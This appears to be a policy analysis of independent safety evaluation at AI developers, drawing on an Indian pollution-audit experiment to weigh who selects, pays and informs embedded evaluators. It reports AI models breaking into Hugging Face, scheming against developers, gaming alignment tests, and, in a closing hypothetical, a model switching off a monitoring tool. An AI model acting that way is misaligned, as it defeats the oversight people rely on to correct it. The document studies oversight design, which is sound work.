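The most important difference between biotech and AI is the FDA's access to evidence. A drug company director who doubts management's account of a trial knows that the FDA will eventually examine the data. At an AI developer, a director who accepts a misleading account may be the last person able to stop the release. This weakens any argument that, because independent directors seem to help in biotech, they would also protect safety at an AI developer.

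Oversight also depends on who sees the first signs of harm. The doctors who treat patients in a trial usually don't work for the drug company, and they can report a bad reaction to the ethics committee that approved the trial. In Anthropic's cases, the company had the transcripts, and the organisations it contacted hadn't noticed the break-ins. An AI company's directors therefore depend more on staff to look for problems and report them than a drug company's directors do.

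Biotech start-ups and AI developers differ less in public disclosure than they seem to. The start-ups in the biotech study were private when they raised their first institutional money, and many had probably tested nothing in people. At that stage, outsiders could probably learn less about a typical start-up's drug than they can now learn about Claude from a system card. The start-ups' directors and investors had to rely on the founders and on their own inquiries, much as OpenAI's do. If a corporate investor or an independent director helped those start-ups, public filings can't have been the main reason.

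Listed drug companies aren't especially open either, and they don't disclose most of the FDA's criticisms. An investor who read only their press releases would often have known as little about safety as a reader of Anthropic's prospectus.

Even the founders of a new biotech company know that the FDA will eventually examine their results, so both they and their investors have a reason to want any fatal flaw found before the company spends another $30 million. An AI developer has less reason to expect anyone to examine its evidence as thoroughly, so its directors need their own sources of information much earlier than a drug company's directors do.

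## Arranging safety oversight from outside the company

An outside reviewer can tell directors what managers leave out, but only if the reviewer doesn't also depend on those managers. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the evaluators who work inside them, decide what those evaluators may see and can ask them to cut evidence from their reports. The best evidence on how such terms affect a reviewer comes from pollution audits in India, where audit firms reported far more truthfully once factories could no longer choose or pay them.

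### What made pollution auditors more truthful

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years. No auditor could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one caught filing a false report could lose its certificate.

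Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants, chose about half at random and changed the terms of those plants' audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than an honest set of measurements usually cost.
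- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old terms, 29% of audits falsely recorded a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. The new terms cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them and would now see their true readings.

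In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the new terms with its own work under the old ones, so more honest firms joining the experiment can't alone explain it. An evaluator's terms can therefore be a problem even if everyone trusts its staff.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, one could still win business by being known as lenient, even with repeat measurements.

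The experiment's results may not fully apply to AI. Engineers who measure the same chimney in the same fortnight can expect similar numbers, but experts can interpret the same transcript of an AI model's behaviour differently. Gujarat's regulator could also act on an honest audit by closing a plant or cutting off its electricity.

### Who reviews AI models now

Britain and the United States both have government institutes that test frontier models. The British government gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. Congress allotted up to $10 million for 2024 to the forerunner of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Both institutes have relied mainly on developers to share models voluntarily. Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons that private reviewers lack, but they answer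 to politicians who may also want their country's AI industry to grow.

The best-known private evaluator is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Private evaluators used to test nearly finished models, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught failures that arose much earlier in development, such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face.

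In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table shows the main terms that the companies and evaluators have made public. A dash means the team's size and length of stay are unclear.

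| Evaluator | Team and time | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far they speed up its research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff tell it |
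| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | — | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

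### Who selects the reviewer

A developer that picks its own reviewer can start quickly and choose people it trusts with secrets, but it can also choose people who are unlikely to embarrass it. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some screening is sensible because the job would attract spies, but a company could use the same power to reject people known for asking awkward questions.

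A board committee without managers would be better at choosing who provides the outside oversight. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this. But they would need advice on who is competent, and much of it would probably come from the company's own staff.

The Gujarat method would take the choice of reviewer away from the developer. An outside body would keep a list of qualified reviewers and draw one at random for each assignment. The main drawback is that the list would be short. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can currently assess a frontier model from the inside. The outside body could still draw individual reviewers at random, or pick at random which of a developer's safety claims to check.

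Outsiders should worry if a developer replaces a reviewer soon after a critical report, or rejects proposed staff without giving reasons. Rotating reviewers regularly would not be enough to prevent capture. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, and more than a quarter of audits there were still false.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose two reviewers each miss a real danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But if they trained together and use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same things. The general formula is

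chance that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is each reviewer's chance of missing the danger and r is the correlation between their mistakes. A correlation of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means the two always miss the same dangers. With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss the danger 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of the time.

Out of 100 dangerous models, one reviewer would miss 20. A second reviewer with no ties to the first would reduce that to 4, but one from the same circle would reduce it only to 12. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real correlation between AI evaluators.

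Some of the correlation between reviewers' errors comes from the developer. If managers show two reviewers the same selected transcripts, both will miss whatever the managers left out, even if the reviewers have no ties to each other. The small number of evaluators adds to the correlation. METR's *Why donate?* describes a joint risk assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, so a blind spot at METR could affect all four.

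### The ties on record

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges also describes a financial connection between METR and investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, once funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation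 programme that Coefficient Giving had financed.

METR's published rules address part of this criticism. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct, and it promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its November review. But its funding rules don't cover friendships, which Gompers and colleagues linked to poor decisions among venture capitalists.

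Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's SSC, founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises CAISI, a government body, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Information. In his statement on joining the board, Christiano didn't mention the CAISI role or say whether he would step aside from any work.

A federal conflict-of-interest law bars government employees, including many part-time advisers, from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director, unless they get a waiver. If the law covers Christiano's post, he would need a waiver to do CAISI work that affects OpenAI's finances. It wouldn't stop him from voting, as a member of the SSC, on a model that CAISI had tested.

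Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, co-founded the testing company Gray Swan. In January 2025, about five months after he joined OpenAI's board, OpenAI's system card for o3-mini described a test of the model's defences carried out with Gray Swan. There seems to be no public rule on whether Kolter must step aside when the SSC considers Gray Swan's work. Publishing one would be easy and would protect both him and the committee.

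Evaluators can also become too close to a developer by helping it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo had earlier worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming. Apollo will now help judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine their developers. The earlier work gives Apollo useful knowledge, but may also make it reluctant to find fault with methods it helped refine.

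### Who pays

Developers could pay reviewers directly, as Gujarat's factories did. Reviews would then be well funded, but a reviewer that needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

METR relies on donors, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and earns a little from advising the European Union's AI Office. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. These arrangements remove the most obvious conflict of interest, which is reviewers earning fees from the developers they review, but they leave reviewers small. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Donors may also belong to the same circle as the developers, as the history of METR's funding shows.

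METR accepts free use of AI models from developers and calls this free use significant. Gyges points out that developers normally sell such access, so it is worth a lot of money. METR needs the models for its work, so a developer that pays METR no cash could still make its research harder by withdrawing the free access.

Goodfire has a different kind of financial tie. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI might still buy Goodfire, and that offer could be worth far more than a reviewer's fee. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an outside assessment.

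A central fund, like the one in Gujarat, would avoid most of these problems. Developers would pay a compulsory levy, and someone else would decide how to spend it. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, a 0.1% levy on computing and infrastructure spending would raise almost $40 million a year from that company alone. But a government or industry body would have to run the fund, and developers would lobby it.

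An audit price too low to cover the work is a warning sign. In Gujarat, factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggested that some auditors weren't taking them. Similarly, if an evaluator has six weeks and a few people to examine a model that thousands of people built, readers of its report should ask which tests it had to skip.

### What access the reviewer gets

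A developer can give outside reviewers anything from the ability to query the finished model to the access an employee has, including training records, internal messages and conversations with staff. Greater access reveals more, but it also increases the risk that secrets will leak and that reviewers will come to see the people they are checking as colleagues.

OpenAI's pilots fall between these extremes. Transluce can use several models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their unedited reasoning, but it says this is not employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an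 approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

This last rule could discourage the people a reviewer most needs to hear from. An engineer who thinks a manager has ignored a danger may not want the company to know they spoke to a reviewer. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

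OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers could then treat a long list of refusals as a warning, even if the report found nothing wrong. Outsiders should also be concerned if a reviewer first learns about a serious incident from the press.

Reviewers who work inside the company find it harder to stay detached. In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that the comparison is misleading, because bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't send them away. American law also makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their post before they can take a job at a bank they examined. OpenAI's rules for its pilots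 also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which matter because evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people.

### Who may publish

A reviewer might report to managers alone, to the board, or to the public. A confidential report can contain all the evidence, but the public has to trust whoever receives it. A public report lets other experts check the reasoning, but it can also help competitors or criminals, so developers usually want to remove some details.

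METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redactions can limit what readers learn from an outside review. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it listed important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the conclusions themselves.

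Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask for confidential information to be removed, but not for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce, by contrast, can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because a model can do harm inside a company long before the public can use it.

The SSC will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Every developer could copy this arrangement, since directors already have a duty to keep secrets. At Anthropic, the trustees could also receive the full report.

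The timing of an assessor's report matters as much as its content. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the finding is about whether a model is safe to release, the public could learn of the problem only after the model is on sale. A fixed limit on the delay would prevent this.

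### What happens after a bad finding

A reviewer is only an adviser if nobody has to act on a bad finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on a developer's decisions. The agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic give evaluators ways to complain and publish, but there is no public sign that any of them lets an evaluator delay a release.

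METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how slowly criticism can work. In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI models could automate research. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR told readers to prefer the original because it addressed the report as Anthropic first wrote it. Keeping both reviews public was a good safeguard, since a developer could otherwise correct its report and make the criticism look mistaken.

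METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. That was too late to inform a decision about those models, though the review can still improve the next risk report.

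One stronger option is to require managers to answer every serious finding in writing before a release. Another is to require the board to vote on it with the reviewer present. The strongest is for an unresolved objection to delay the release automatically until a committee of outside directors lifts the delay.

An automatic delay will sometimes hold up safe models, because reviewers also raise false alarms. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent. If either can trigger a delay, they will hold up 19% of safe models (1 − 0.9²). A short delay with a deadline for the committee's vote would limit the damage. If the same finding appears in review after review, the developer probably isn't acting on it.

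### The standards body that developers are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create an industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would set some of these terms for everyone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hadn't said how it would enforce its rules.

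SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The firms FINRA regulates fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Brokers generally must join to deal with the public, and FINRA can fine or expel them. Without government backing, SAFA would resemble FINRA more in its funding than in its powers.

The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support. According to 李, the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

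Some of the people under consideration come from the same circle as today's evaluators. 李 reports that the working group had discussed METR founder Beth Barnes and Christiano as scientific advisers, though it hadn't approached everyone on its list. If Christiano accepted while keeping his other roles, he would advise an industry standard-setter, a government tester and the board committee of a company that the other two were checking. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan to be chief executive. He was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and before that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture-capital firm.

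The body's funding and membership raise further doubts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and first proposed the body, wrote that its funding should probably come mostly from industry so that it could afford skilled staff and computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reports that the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Meta and many developers of open models weren't expected to be part of the first round of assessments.

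SAFA could still be useful if it ran a central fund and assigned auditors at random. Certifying auditors without changing who chooses and pays them would repeat Gujarat's old system, in which every auditor had a certificate. The working group was also debating whether SAFA should test models itself, because some members thought CAISI lacked the resources.

### Whether outsiders have the expertise

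People usually defend close ties by saying that hardly anyone else understands these models. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). A reviewer who can't tell a software fault from deception could approve a dangerous model or delay a safe one. A rule that excluded everyone with a history like Christiano's would leave few people to choose from.

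In the earlier calculation, a second expert from the same circle, whose mistakes had a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, left a 12% chance that both would miss a danger. An outsider whose mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's could miss 60% of dangers and still do as well, because the first reviewer misses 20% and 0.2 × 0.6 is also 12%. Real outsiders' mistakes wouldn't be completely unrelated, since some dangers are hard for anyone to see, and outsiders might raise more false alarms. But a moderately skilled outsider can be worth more as a second reviewer than another insider.

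Much of the oversight work does not require AI specialists. An experienced auditor can check whether staff ran the promised tests before the release date, whether managers changed a threshold after seeing the results, and whether monitoring covers every system where the model runs. Specialists are still needed to assess what a model might do in new circumstances.

Even specialists have no settled way to answer those questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because the science of losing control of AI is so new. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR, wants the evidence to be public so that people don't have to rely on private expert judgement. This weakens the case for leaving oversight to a small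 group, because a group without reliable methods has less of an advantage over well-informed outsiders.

### A checklist for one release decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. In January its own testers find that the model switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 long tasks. Managers blame a software fault. An outside evaluator has been working in the office for four months and tends to agree. The board's safety committee could go through these questions:

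1. Who chose the reviewer? Managers chose the first one, so the committee asks an outside body to draw a second from an approved list.
2. Who pays the reviewers, and who might hire them next? A central fund pays the second reviewer. One member of the first team has applied for a job at the developer and leaves the review.
3. Would both reviewers miss the same things? The first name drawn used to work with the embedded team, so the outside body draws again and gets a computer-security specialist.
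4. Have the reviewers seen what staff have seen? They receive all 200 transcripts and the engineers' messages about the fault, and they interview the engineers without a manager present.
5. Has anyone repeated the test? Repeating 20% of the tasks, as in Gujarat, would be too few. If the true rate is 3 in 200, a rerun of 40 tasks has about a 55% chance of showing nothing, so the second reviewer reruns all 200, which cuts that chance to about 5%.
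6. Who gets the full report, and when? The committee receives it without redactions on 15 February. The public version comes out before the release and states what the developer removed.
7. What happens if the reviewers disagree? The board decided in January that any unresolved objection would delay the launch until the committee voted. The second reviewer finds that the model switched off the tool four times with the software fault repaired, so the developer doesn't release it on 1 March.
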